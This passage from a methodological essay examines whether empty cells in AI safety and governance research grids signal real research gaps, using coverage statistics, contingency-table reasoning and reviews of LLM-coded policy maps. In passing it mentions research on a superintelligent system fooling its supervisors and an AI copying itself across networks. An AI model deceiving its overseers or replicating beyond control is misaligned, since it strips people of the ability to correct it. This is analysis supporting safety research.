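The average score was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight domains, which makes 168 larger cells. Franklin reports that 58 percent of these score 0, 30 percent score 1, 10 percent score 2 and 2 percent score 3. The post quotes average domain scores such as 0.3, so some of the zeros may be mentions that Franklin rounded down. Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, 0.30.

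Eleven subcategories had almost no coverage in any instrument. They include monitoring for deceptive alignment, safeguards against people losing skills they leave to AI, coordination in a crisis, and macroprudential regulation of AI (rules that protect a whole economic system rather than single firms). Franklin writes that the matrix "provides a menu" and calls the eleven "high-value targets" for research.

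The averages can understate coverage because a risk doesn't need 21 instruments to deal with it. If one law dealt with a risk thoroughly and the other 20 instruments ignored it, its average would be 3/21, or about 0.14. A risk that three declarations mentioned in passing would have the same average. The highest score for each risk would be a better measure of coverage, although a law in one region protects only some of the people exposed. The grid has so few 3s that using the highest scores would probably not show that many of Franklin's risks are well covered, but the problem with averaging is still a reason not to treat 0.64 as a measure of how well protected anyone is.

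Nearly all the 3s belong to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and applies to AI only where platforms use it. By including it, Franklin in effect accepted that a law can cover an AI risk without being about AI. Franklin could have included competition, employment and financial laws on the same basis.

Franklin knows that such laws matter. The post concludes that the outcome for every risk currently depends on some mix of luck, companies' good will, and whether "non-AI policies and institutions" are flexible enough. But it doesn't check which of the eleven items on its menu those policies already cover.

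Franklin says the economic scores are low because people who write AI rules concentrate on what they already have tools for, such as safety tests. They may instead have left markets, jobs and banks to the authorities that already oversee them. Both explanations would produce the same grid, so the only way to choose between them is to look at the laws that cover those areas.

### What general law already reaches

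Franklin suggests three measures for the neglected domains: a permanent body able to monitor concentration in AI infrastructure, mandatory reporting when AI changes a workforce by more than a set amount, and rules that take effect when models reach certain levels of capability. Franklin adds that "None of these exist today".

Competition authorities already do part of the job of watching for concentration. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival chatbot makers back onto WhatsApp while the Commission investigates whether shutting them out broke EU competition law (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta had offered them access for a fee, which the Commission's competition chief called "not economically sustainable for competitors". If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. A binding rule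 with a penalty like that scores 3 on Franklin's scale. The Commission had threatened to force Meta to act in April, the month Franklin's post appeared.

The evidence for transfer is unusually good here because Meta contested the matter. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

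This coverage is narrow, though. The temporary order expires in June 2029 at the latest, Meta has said it will appeal, and the case concerns one company's control over one route to customers. EU law forbids abusing a dominant position but not holding one, so a lab that left all its rivals behind by training a better model would have broken no rule. Meta complained that the order benefits OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies, and letting them onto WhatsApp will not make the market for leading models less concentrated. Speed is another weakness. Chan writes that the Commission has occasionally turned to temporary orders after critics said its years-long investigations were too slow to rein in big technology companies.

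Labour law covers less of Franklin's gap. In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. This is mandatory reporting above a threshold, and it applies whether the cause is AI or a lost contract. But the federal law does not require employers to state the cause, and a company that stops hiring because AI does the work does not have to report it, so nobody could count the jobs lost to AI from these notices. This part of the gap is real, although filling it might take only an extra question on a form and a way to count hiring freezes.

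In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other firms since January 2025 to manage their dependence on outside technology suppliers. Supervisors can also oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. If many banks rented a model from the same company, these rules would apply whether or not they mention AI. They would be less help if banks with similar models all sold the same shares at once, because no supplier would have failed. Popchanovska and colleagues cite several studies of how AI in finance could contribute to sudden crashes of this kind. A supervisor's review of how far banks rely on one supplier's models would be evidence that the cell is covered for that dependence.

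None of these three bodies of law has rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability, since their purposes don't require measuring what a model can do. The closest equivalent is in the AI Act, which is in Franklin's grid. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a rough substitute for capability.

General law therefore covers some of what Franklin scored as unaddressed, but leaves a good deal uncovered. Crisis coordination is also partly covered. Franklin points out that aviation, nuclear power and finance have international bodies for emergencies and that AI has none. Those bodies would presumably still respond if AI caused an emergency in their field, such as a banking panic set off by trading software. But there might be no body to respond if a system copied itself across computer networks in several countries.

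The label "macroprudential AI regulation" on the menu fits only laws about AI, so it excludes general laws such as banking law, however well they protect the economy.

Even where no law of any kind applies, the empty cell shows a missing rule rather than missing research. Monitoring for deceptive alignment is on the menu because the 21 instruments barely address it, but Arb Research's 2025 review listed 26 research agendas that might help with the danger of a superintelligent system fooling its supervisors. A researcher who picks this item would probably do better to study how a regulator could require such monitoring than to assume nobody is working on the monitoring itself.

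### Rows that cross the whole grid

A better grid layout can prevent many cells from looking empty when the relevant work is filed elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues catalogue open technical problems in AI governance in a grid of six capacities by four targets. The capacities are what people must be able to do to govern AI, such as verifying a developer's claims. The targets are the parts of AI that governance acts on: data, computing hardware, models, and deployment.

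A full grid of six capacities and four targets would have 24 cells. Reuel and colleagues divide only four of the capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) by target, which gives 16 cells, and each contains at least one open problem. The other two capacities, operationalization (turning laws and principles into technical procedures) and ecosystem monitoring (tracking how AI is developing and what effects it has), each span all four targets without being divided.

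Splitting those bands into cells would have left some cells empty. Operationalization contains only two problem areas, translating governance goals into requirements and correcting systems after deployment, so filing each under a single target would have left at least two of the four cells empty. A reader could then have wrongly concluded that nobody had considered operationalization for data, even though the work on translating goals applies to data as much as to the other targets.

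The paper also has an index by readers' background, which lists the problem of detecting and authorising dangerous uses while a model is running under machine-learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity and cryptography. A cryptographer can find the problem there without knowing that it is filed in the cell for security and deployment.

Some problems still end up where readers might not look for them. Reuel and colleagues do not include organisational processes as a target, and they discuss the technical difficulties of these processes under whichever target fits best. For example, respecting artists' wishes not to have AI trained on their work comes under assessing data, because a developer first has to find the copyrighted samples. Someone who added a column for organisational processes would find it blank and would need to know about this decision to understand why.

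The same layout would suit Saha and colleagues' grid, where the whistleblower protection row was empty, with a separate blank for every risk, including the misunderstood accent. If that row were a single band, readers would see one blank and understand that the corpus contained nothing on whistleblowers, rather than mistaking this for dozens of separate gaps.

Bands can also hide gaps. A band implies that the work in it applies to every column, and that claim should go through the transfer test too. For example, mapping the supply chain for computer chips may do little to help anyone trace where training data came from. If so, the band covers an empty cell that readers should see.

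### 831 mitigations in search of risks

A large MIT database of ways to reduce AI risk does not yet systematically link them to the risks. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) took 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted 815 of them into 23 subcategories, which Saha and colleagues later borrowed. Seven of the documents explicitly link mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly, and four do not link them at all. Saeri and colleagues call matching the mitigations to risks "a critical next step".

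*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that shows MIT's collections of risks, incidents and governance documents side by side but leaves the reader to draw the connections. A systematic match between risks and mitigations had not yet been made by April 2026, though Michaels was "exploring" one.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an early release of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database, explains that the match matters because somebody worried about misinformation would probably need different measures from somebody worried about a model with dangerous capabilities. This is true of only some mitigations. Labelling AI-generated images helps against misinformation but not against a model that can design pathogens. A plan for taking a faulty model offline is useful against almost any harm, but only while the developer controls every copy,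 so even this general measure would need a note on its limits.

Counting mitigations also puts general methods at a disadvantage, because a general method can take up a single line in a list however many risks it reduces. The 13 documents yielded 127 mitigations for testing and auditing but only nine for model alignment, a scarcity the MIT AI Risk Initiative highlighted. Those nine entries might cover more risks than the 127 on testing, or far fewer. Saeri and colleagues ask whether the rare categories are "merely uncommonly mentioned or in fact neglected". Checking what each mitigation has been shown to work on might answer that question, but more counting will not.

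MIT's 23 subcategories barely cover general law, because they describe what organisations that build or use AI can do themselves. Popchanovska and colleagues found this omission when they used news reports to study how people had responded to AI incidents. They used a language model to attach 23,994 labels to the responses in 6,893 articles, and 9,629 of the labels, about 40 percent, did not fit any of the subcategories. The additions they needed included court cases, regulators' orders, compensation and market bans. A grid that crosses the original 23 subcategories with a list of risks therefore has no row for recording that a court has already dealt with a risk.

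However, not every response is protective. One of the new categories is for companies that deny responsibility, and even a fine may not prevent the next incident. Counting every recorded response as coverage would be the opposite mistake from Franklin's.

Some map-makers may be better off with a list of links than a grid of cells. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, has a framework that connects more than 100 regulations, more than 80 risk scenarios and more than 100 controls, according to a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. In a list of links, one control can connect to 20 risks, and nobody has to decide where it belongs. Each link could also include a note on what has to transfer and who has checked.

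## How many cells would be empty by chance?

After a map-maker has ruled out the impossible cells and looked for relevant work elsewhere in the grid, many cells may still be empty simply because the grid has more cells than the papers could fill. The third premise behind a research gap is that the emptiness goes beyond what this shortage of papers would explain. A little arithmetic is usually enough to check that premise.

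### Eighty papers in three grids

Imagine that n papers fall at random into a grid of k cells, one cell per paper, and that every cell is equally likely. One paper misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/k, so all n papers miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^n. Adding up that probability over all k cells gives the expected number of empty cells:

k(1 − 1/k)^n

The table below uses the example of 80 papers, the number in Delaney and colleagues' map of safety research at AI companies. The last column shows how many papers it would take, on average, for every cell to have at least one.

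| Grid | Cells | Papers per cell | Expected empty cells | Papers needed to fill the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 72 |
| 8 × 11 | 88 | 0.9 | 35 | 445 |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.6 | 82 | 799 |

With the same 80 papers, the first map would look complete, but more than half of the last one would look neglected. The number of papers needed to fill a grid grows so fast because, once most cells are filled, new papers mostly land in cells that already have some.

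The actual number of empty cells varies around the expected number. In the 88-cell grid, where the expected number is 35, it would usually fall between about 29 and 41, so 38 empty cells would need no explanation, but 55 would.

The share of cells left empty by chance depends mostly on the average number of papers per cell. In a large grid, about 37 percent of cells stay empty with an average of one paper per cell, 14 percent with two, and 5 percent with three. Someone with 80 papers who wants to expect less than one empty cell can use at most about 25 cells, or a five-by-five grid.

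### Popular and unpopular categories

Real categories are not equally popular, which raises the expected number of empty cells. Suppose that in the 20-cell grid, ten popular cells attract 90 percent of the papers and ten unpopular cells share the rest. The popular cells would almost certainly have received a paper anyway, so the extra papers there fill almost no additional cells. Each unpopular cell now has a 45 percent chance of staying empty, so the expected number of empty cells rises from 0.3 to about 4.5.

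A better estimate takes the popularity of each row and column as given. If researchers' choice of method has nothing to do with the threat they study, the expected number of papers in a cell is:

row total × column total ÷ n

For example, if three of the 80 papers use one method and eight address one threat, the expected number that do both by chance is 3 × 8 / 80 = 0.3. The probability of finding none is about e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. An empty cell is by far the most likely result, so it isn't evidence that anyone has neglected the combination.

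*Statistical Enumeration of Groups by Double Cosets* (2021) uses the same formula and treats zeros as a sign that the independence assumption fails. This makes sense where the expected counts are large. If the two are independent, a method with 20 papers and a threat with 24 should share about six, and the chance of finding none is well under 1 percent. Where the expected count is 0.3, a zero is likely even under independence, so it doesn't indicate that the assumption fails.

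As a rough rule, a cell's expected count must be about three before it has less than a 5 percent chance of being empty by chance alone. That standard is too lenient for someone who inspects a whole grid and reports whatever stands out, because 88 cells could produce about four false alarms. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm near 5 percent requires an expected count of seven or eight, which few cells in an 80-paper grid can have.

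### Shuffling the labels

A computer can do the same check without any formulas. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) describes a test that the sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed for a method of comparing cases. An analyst randomly reassigns the values in a dataset, keeping the totals the same, and checks whether the method finds as much in the scrambled data as in the real data. For a research grid, the analyst would keep each paper's method, shuffle the threats among the papers, count the empty cells, and repeat this a thousand times.

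The earlier table of research agendas, built from Arb Research's data, has four empty cells out of 21. It includes 62 agendas with a recorded target case. If each agenda were equally likely to fall in any cell, only one cell would be empty on average. But the review's sections range from 23 such agendas to one. Shuffling the target cases among the agendas would leave an average of 3.6 cells empty, so four is about what chance would produce.

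Two of the four empty cells were unavoidable. The multi-agent section has only one agenda with a recorded target case, and that agenda can fill only one of the row's three cells. The empty worst-case cell in that row therefore doesn't show that researchers are neglecting worst-case research on systems with many interacting AIs.

Only the empty cell for theoretical work on the average case stands out, though I would not call it neglect. With nine theory agendas and 25 average-case agendas, the expected count is 3.6, and shuffling would leave the cell empty less than 1 percent of the time.

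 People tend to turn to theory when they expect ordinary testing to fail, which is a pessimistic assumption from the start.

### What a single zero allows

How much research could exist in a cell if the corpus contains none? Suppose the 80 papers are a random sample from a much larger literature, and a share p of that literature belongs in the cell. All 80 papers miss the cell with probability (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.7 percent. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the true share could therefore be as high as 3.7 percent. (Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three.)

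In a literature of 2,000 papers, that share would be more than 70. An average cell in the 88-cell grid holds 1.1 percent of the literature, so a cell could hold three times the average share and still appear empty.

If the 80 papers are everything the field has published, the share is exactly zero, with no sampling error. The cell may still be empty simply because 80 papers cannot cover 88 cells. Most AI safety corpora are neither complete nor random samples, because they come from chosen venues or websites, so the true share could be even higher than 3.7 percent.

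### Structural and sampling zeros

Statisticians call a table of counts like this a contingency table and distinguish two kinds of zero in it. A structural zero is a combination that cannot occur, such as a three-year-old at secondary school, the example in *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021). A sampling zero, also called a random zero, is a combination that could occur but is missing from the data. *Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables* (2025) attributes sampling zeros to small samples or rare events.

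Structural zeros are the cells that get an X in a cross-consistency assessment. They should be removed before applying the formulas above. Suppose 30 of the 88 cells are impossible. The 80 papers can then fall into only 58 cells and would leave about 14 of those empty, for a total of about 44 empty cells. Someone who applied the formula to all 88 cells would expect about 35 and might look for an explanation for the other nine.

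*Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024) reports that structural zeros often make up more than 90 to 95 percent of the possible cells in real datasets, and that ignoring them can badly distort a model's estimates. Such datasets describe people by many characteristics at once, so many combinations are impossible, such as a five-year-old veteran. A grid with only two axes will usually have fewer structural zeros.

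Two kinds of zero may not be enough to classify empty cells. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) calls the usual theory of empty cells somewhat informal and proposes a longer list. A combination may be logically impossible, or possible but absent from the population the data come from. It may exist in the population but be missing from the sample, or the people collecting the data may have had no way to observe it. Someone looking for research gaps wants to find possible studies that no one in the field has done, but all of these cases look the same in a table of counts.

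A research map can therefore reasonably leave some cells undecided. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* has a category for zeros where the combination could be either impossible or possible but unobserved. The map could mark such cells with a question mark until somebody examines them.

### Logical remainders

Social scientists face the same problem when they compare countries. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, looks for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome, such as a generous welfare state. The analyst makes a truth table with one row for every combination, so five yes-or-no conditions produce 2^5 = 32 rows.

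Schneider and Wagemann (2012), in *Limited diversity and logical remainders*, define a logical remainder as a row with too few cases to test, and they sort remainders by source. An impossible remainder is a structural zero. An arithmetic remainder arises because there are too few cases for the number of rows. A clustered remainder arises because the cases bunch in certain rows, leaving others empty even when there are plenty of cases.

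Arithmetic remainders are hard to avoid. Schneider and Wagemann (2006) point out in *Reducing complexity in Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* that 16 cases need not fill 16 rows, because several cases may share one. If the cases fell at random, nearly six rows would be empty on average, and the chance of filling all 16 would be about one in a million. With eight conditions there are 256 rows, and filling them all at random would take nearly 1,600 cases on average.

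The formula can help show whether cells are empty because there are few cases or because the cases cluster. Cooper, Glaesser and Thomson (2014), in *Schneider and Wagemann's proposed Enhanced Standard Analysis for Ragin's Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, reprint a truth table of ten attempts to shame countries or fishing fleets into conserving fish stocks. Of its 32 rows, 24 are empty. Ten cases placed at random would leave about 23 empty, so the small number of cases explains nearly all the empty rows.

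*The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of a QCA textbook, has a table of 18 European countries between the world wars, again with 32 rows. Of these, 23 are empty, whereas chance would leave about 18, or 19 after allowing for some conditions being more common than others. In the simple model, which gives 18, the typical deviation is only about 1.4 rows, so these countries do cluster. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had all five of the conditions thought to help democracy survive, including literacy and economic development, while Greece, Portugal and Spain had none.

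Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, argue that this kind of clustering is typical of social life. Education, income and prestige tend to go together, and history restricts the possibilities further. For example, South America has few countries that Spain or Portugal did not colonise. More data may not help. *The Logical Minimization* mentions a study of 17,000 people in a British birth cohort whose cases still had too little variety.

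This difference suggests a test for research maps. As a corpus grows, arithmetic blanks should fill, clustered ones should mostly remain, and impossible ones should never fill. Because AI safety is growing fast, a map-maker can redo the map with the same categories after only a year and see which blanks are left.

QCA researchers also have to decide what to assume about a remainder. Ragin and Sonnett give an invented example of 19 countries, in which every country with a strong left-wing party also has strong unions and a generous welfare state. To judge whether the parties could have achieved this without strong unions, researchers have to assume what would happen in a country that had a strong left-wing party but no strong unions.

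When a combination has no cases, QCA software can assign it whichever outcome makes the explanation simpler. Ragin and Sonnett object to accepting these outcomes mechanically and want researchers to judge each one from what they know about the subject. Labelling every empty cell in a research grid a gap is mechanical in the same way. In Ragin and Sonnett's example, the missing combination may not need a special explanation, because its row would be empty about 11 percent of the time even if parties and unions were unrelated.

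### When papers do not fall at random

Researchers choose their topics, so none of these random models describes how a field grows. A grant programme, a new dataset or a successful paper can lead to a series of papers on one combination. If the 80 papers came in 20 groups of four, and each group landed in a single cell, the 88-cell grid would have about 70 empty cells instead of 35.

Other habits leave fewer empty cells. If the map-maker assigned every paper to two cells, only about 14 would be empty. Researchers who deliberately avoid topics that others have already covered would also leave fewer empty cells than chance would. A shuffling test can account for groups and multiple labels if it moves each group, or each paper's full set of threats, as a unit, but it can't account for habits that nobody has recorded.

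The random model is still useful as a benchmark. If a grid has about as many empty cells as chance would produce, their number is no evidence that researchers are avoiding anything. One of those cells could still be a seriously neglected topic, because a single extra empty cell is within the variation expected by chance. If a grid has many more empty cells than expected, neglect is one possible explanation. Another is that researchers cluster on combinations that are easier to study or more useful.

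The formula based on row and column totals also misses methods that researchers have ignored altogether, though it can show that they have avoided a particular pairing of method and threat. If a method has no papers, its row total is zero, so the expected count in every cell of that row is also zero, which matches the empty cells. *Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables* treats tables with a whole row of sampling zeros separately, because they leave some probabilities undefined.

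### Splitting and merging categories

Suppose a grid's cell for unlearning and misuse holds one paper, on removing knowledge of virology. If the map-maker splits misuse into biological weapons, hacking and fraud, the paper goes under biological weapons and the other two cells are empty, even though no research has changed. If each paper goes in only one cell, m papers can fill at most m of the cells created by a split.

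If the 80 links between countermeasures and risks in Saha and colleagues' review fell at random, a grid of the 24 broadest combinations would have less than one empty cell on average. Crossing the six broad risk categories with MIT's 23 subcategories of countermeasure makes 138 cells, of which about 77 would be empty. In the finest grid, nearly all of the 1,932 cells would be empty.

Ritchey has a rule for choosing the number of categories in a morphological model. The analyst can merge two adjacent values on a list if they get the same assessment against everything else in the model, and should split a value that is so broad it hides important differences. When a group disagrees about how many values it needs, Ritchey advises starting with the longer list and settling the matter during the assessment. He also warns against "false resolution", which is dividing a model more finely than the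 available knowledge justifies.

The rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization in Dung and Mai's verdict table are identical and meet this rule, so they could be merged in that table. They would probably need to stay separate in a map of who is working on what, because they are different research programmes.

On a count grid, the rule should apply to judgments about what is possible or what would transfer, rather than to the counts. Two rarely studied threats can easily have the same pattern of blanks by chance. Merging biological weapons with fraud because their blanks match would combine problems that need different experts and safeguards.

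Merging cells can also hide a gap. Fifty papers on fraud would fill a broad misuse cell even if nobody had written about biological weapons. So it is better to read a grid at two or three levels of detail than to look for one correct level. The map-maker should choose these levels before sorting the papers, to avoid picking those that produce the most striking gaps.

A group of empty cells can be stronger evidence of a gap than a single empty cell. Suppose 12 neighbouring cells each have an expected count of 0.3. Each has a 74 percent chance of being empty. Together they have an expected count of 3.6, so the chance that all 12 are empty is less than 3 percent. If the 12 cells form one broad category that the map-maker chose in advance, the empty block deserves a closer look.

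The four empty rows in Saha and colleagues' grid are blanks of this larger kind. If their 80 links had fallen at random over 29 equally likely rows, one for each MIT subcategory and each of the six groups they added, fewer than two rows would have been empty on average. Four is more than that, though some countermeasures are bound to be less popular than others. The missing work on model alignment is therefore a better sign of a research gap than any single blank among the 1,932, such as the one pairing whistleblowers with misunderstood accents.

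## Can the search or the sorting of papers create a false empty cell?

A cell can look empty because the map-maker missed existing work or filed it in the wrong cell. The fourth premise behind calling an empty cell a research gap is that the map-maker did neither.

Existing work can be missing from a grid for five reasons. The corpus may exclude it because of its language, country, venue or type. For example, a search of English-language conference papers would miss a Chinese technical standard or a safety report on a company's website. The work may be unpublished. It may use different words from the search, as when engineers write about drone swarms and the map-maker searches for "multi-agent risk". The map-maker may give it one label when it needs two. Finally, the person coding the papers may make a mistake, like the one Delaney and colleagues had to correct.

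### One model and a thousand documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, have used a language model to map what AI rules cover. Their corpus is AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in October 2025. An April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents.

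The team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six CSET reports. The comparison looked at cost as well as agreement, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the map for 684 US federal documents. For each of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy, the model decides whether a document has no coverage, minimal coverage (a few sentences at most) or good coverage (clear, explicit measures, usually at least a paragraph).

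Six documents and 24 risks make 144 judgments, which may be enough to choose between models but is a poor test for rare risks. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. A random sample of six of these documents would miss all nine more than 90 percent of the time, so a trial of this size would probably not show whether the model recognises the risk. A better trial would include documents chosen because they discuss rare risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and uses spot checks in the meantime.

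### How coders go wrong

In a similar task, *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to label passages about AI in company annual reports, and compared its labels with a human annotator's on 474 passages. For a list of ten risks, the average overlap was 0.33, where overlap is the number of labels both gave divided by the number of different labels given by either. If the human marks a passage "cybersecurity" and the model marks it "cybersecurity", "privacy" and "jobs", the overlap is one third. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the model adding labels in this way, and many of the added labels were valid. On the simpler question of what type of mention a passage was, the model gave 91 to 97 percent of the labels the human had given.

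Humans also disagree with one another. *Unmitigated?* (2026) applies MIT's 24 risks to documents from the world's largest companies and measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. Replacing one human reviewer with another could therefore change which cells look empty at least as much as replacing a human with a model.

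A coder that gives too many labels mostly fills cells that should be empty. If none of the 684 documents in a corpus discuss a risk, but the coder wrongly finds it in 1 percent of them, it will put about seven documents in a cell that should have none. The coder creates a false empty cell only if it misses every relevant document. If it catches 95 percent of relevant documents and its errors are independent, it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing all the documents in a cell that should have three.

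Errors often aren't independent, though. A model that applies the wrong definition of a category can misclassify every document in the same way, as happened in the MIT map.

### Which risks look neglected?

Hung and colleagues give these counts for some of the most and least covered risks in the federal documents:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
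| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 251 | 41 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The risks in the last five rows are also the least covered in the full map, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. At the top, the full map has privacy and transparency instead of the competitive dynamics found in the federal documents.

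The number of empty categories depends on what counts as coverage. Only AI welfare is empty if any mention counts, but the devaluation of human effort is also empty if the coverage must be good.

The high rank of governance failure is unreliable. The category covers documents about regulation that fails to keep up with AI, but the MIT team found that the model scores documents too highly when they contain governance-related language, which nearly every document in the archive does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model applies the category too poorly for its ranking to be used. Hung and colleagues' scoring rules exclude documents that merely describe governance structures, yet the category still has more documents with good coverage than any other risk. Their abstract also names governance among the risks that get more attention. Readers should ignore that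 claim about governance until people have checked a sample of the 267 documents.

Hung and colleagues may also have missorted some documents, because in their appendix they swapped the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. If the error is only in the table, the sorting is unaffected. If the model used the swapped descriptions to sort the documents, some of the 160 listed under fraud may be about cyberattacks or weapons, and some of the 112 listed under cyberattacks and weapons may be about fraud.

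The zero for AI welfare is much more reliable. If the model had wrongly assigned this topic to even 1 percent of the documents, the chance of finding none in 684 would be about one in a thousand. The model tends to assign too many topics, so its failure to assign this one to any document is good evidence that federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026 do not address AI welfare. Multi-agent risks are probably also rare in these documents, though several of the nine assigned that topic could be errors, and the model may have missed documents on drone swarms that never use the usual terms.

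These results apply to a particular collection of documents. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy*, AGORA began with its deepest coverage in US federal laws, but it also included hundreds of other documents, with a particular focus on China. Most of the documents in the MIT map are American, in English and from the federal government, and the MIT team says these documents do not represent AI governance worldwide.

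### From deployment to data collection

The model also judged which of the OECD framework's six lifecycle stages each document covers, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents mention risks most often in relation to the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage, rather than the stage of collecting and processing data. It calls this a "post-hoc framing" and infers that current governance favours late controls over early intervention. It suggests that more attention to socioeconomic and other risks at the data stage may help introduce protections earlier.

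The corpus could produce this pattern even if lawmakers had given data plenty of attention. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA leaves out general laws by design, and some general laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, directly affect how developers collect data. The exclusion therefore probably removes more from the data column than from the others.

The American focus also affects the counts. Of the 684 federal documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention other public administration. An agency that buys a finished chatbot collects no training data, so guidance on how its staff should use the chatbot has little reason to discuss data collection. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has an article on the quality of the data that developers use to train high-risk systems. A count of documents gives the whole Act the same weight as a short memo.

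The stages are ambiguous here too. If a paper warns that biased training data will lead to unfair hiring, a coder could reasonably put the warning under data collection, deployment or both.

And the data column isn't empty. Five risks appear at all six stages, among them privacy, security and the doubtful category of governance failure.

A narrower finding probably still holds: mostly American documents written specifically about AI link risks more often to the use of a system than to the collection of its data. But to support the advice, someone would have to add the relevant privacy and copyright law and check whether the data stage still had little coverage. The MIT team has also coded which actors each document addresses, so it could repeat the count for rules aimed at developers. If those rules also rarely cover data collection, the case for the advice would be stronger.

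### Eleven institutions

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also found too little attention to one end of the lifecycle, in this case deployment. The two findings do not conflict, because the first is about rules and this one is about research.

The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They conclude that the companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. Papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and a few other high-risk areas make up only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers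 and 6 percent of the universities'.

The eleven institutions were chosen for their contributions to AI research, so they are good places to look for work on building models. Research on what happens after release is more likely to come from people who see the models in use. A hospital may study how its doctors use a chatbot, and a bank may study its own trading software, but neither study would be counted unless it had a co-author at one of the eleven. The list also leaves out government testers, non-profit evaluators and universities outside the United States. A claim about gaps in AI research as a whole would require a search by topic, regardless of where the authors work.

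The comparison between companies and universities is less vulnerable, because much the same search covered both groups. But Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, and these discuss some of the risks, including persuasion. Universities rarely publish anything similar, so leaving them out mainly lowers the companies' count. The search also missed an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. That paper is about alignment, so including it would have supported their conclusion, but a search that misses such a prominent paper can easily miss obscure work on deployment.

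The search terms created some of the gaps. Strauss and colleagues looked for high-risk topics by matching words in titles and abstracts. Their list for medicine was "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper on X-ray-reading models that mentioned only "patients" and "radiologists". They report that no paper covered the risk of people forming relationships with chatbots, but their list for behavioural risks had no word for relationships, companionship or emotional attachment. The search would find a study of people who fall in love with a chatbot only if the study also used a listed word, such as "addictive" or "persuasive".

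Sorting each safety paper into only one of eight categories also caused trouble. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, ended up under alignment and other headings. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted the behavioural papers separately. Anyone who looked only at the eight categories would have underestimated their number.

Their division of testing papers into work before and after deployment is also shaky. They asked two language models to sort these papers, and both left many unclassified. "When pushed", Claude put most of the papers it had left unclassified in the pre-deployment group. They estimated from this sorting that 15 to 35 percent of testing papers deal substantively with deployment, but the figure could have been higher if the unclassified papers had been sorted by hand.

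Some of the missing research may exist inside the companies. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind has slowed the release of its research to stay competitive, and note that companies hold detailed records of how people use their products. A company could study addiction among its users for years without adding a paper to the corpus. The public would still lack the knowledge, but funding someone to repeat the research from scratch would be a poor remedy.

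Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data from deployed systems. This advice is more reliable than the paper counts, because outsiders need the data whether companies study the harms privately or not at all.

### Exam questions about losing control

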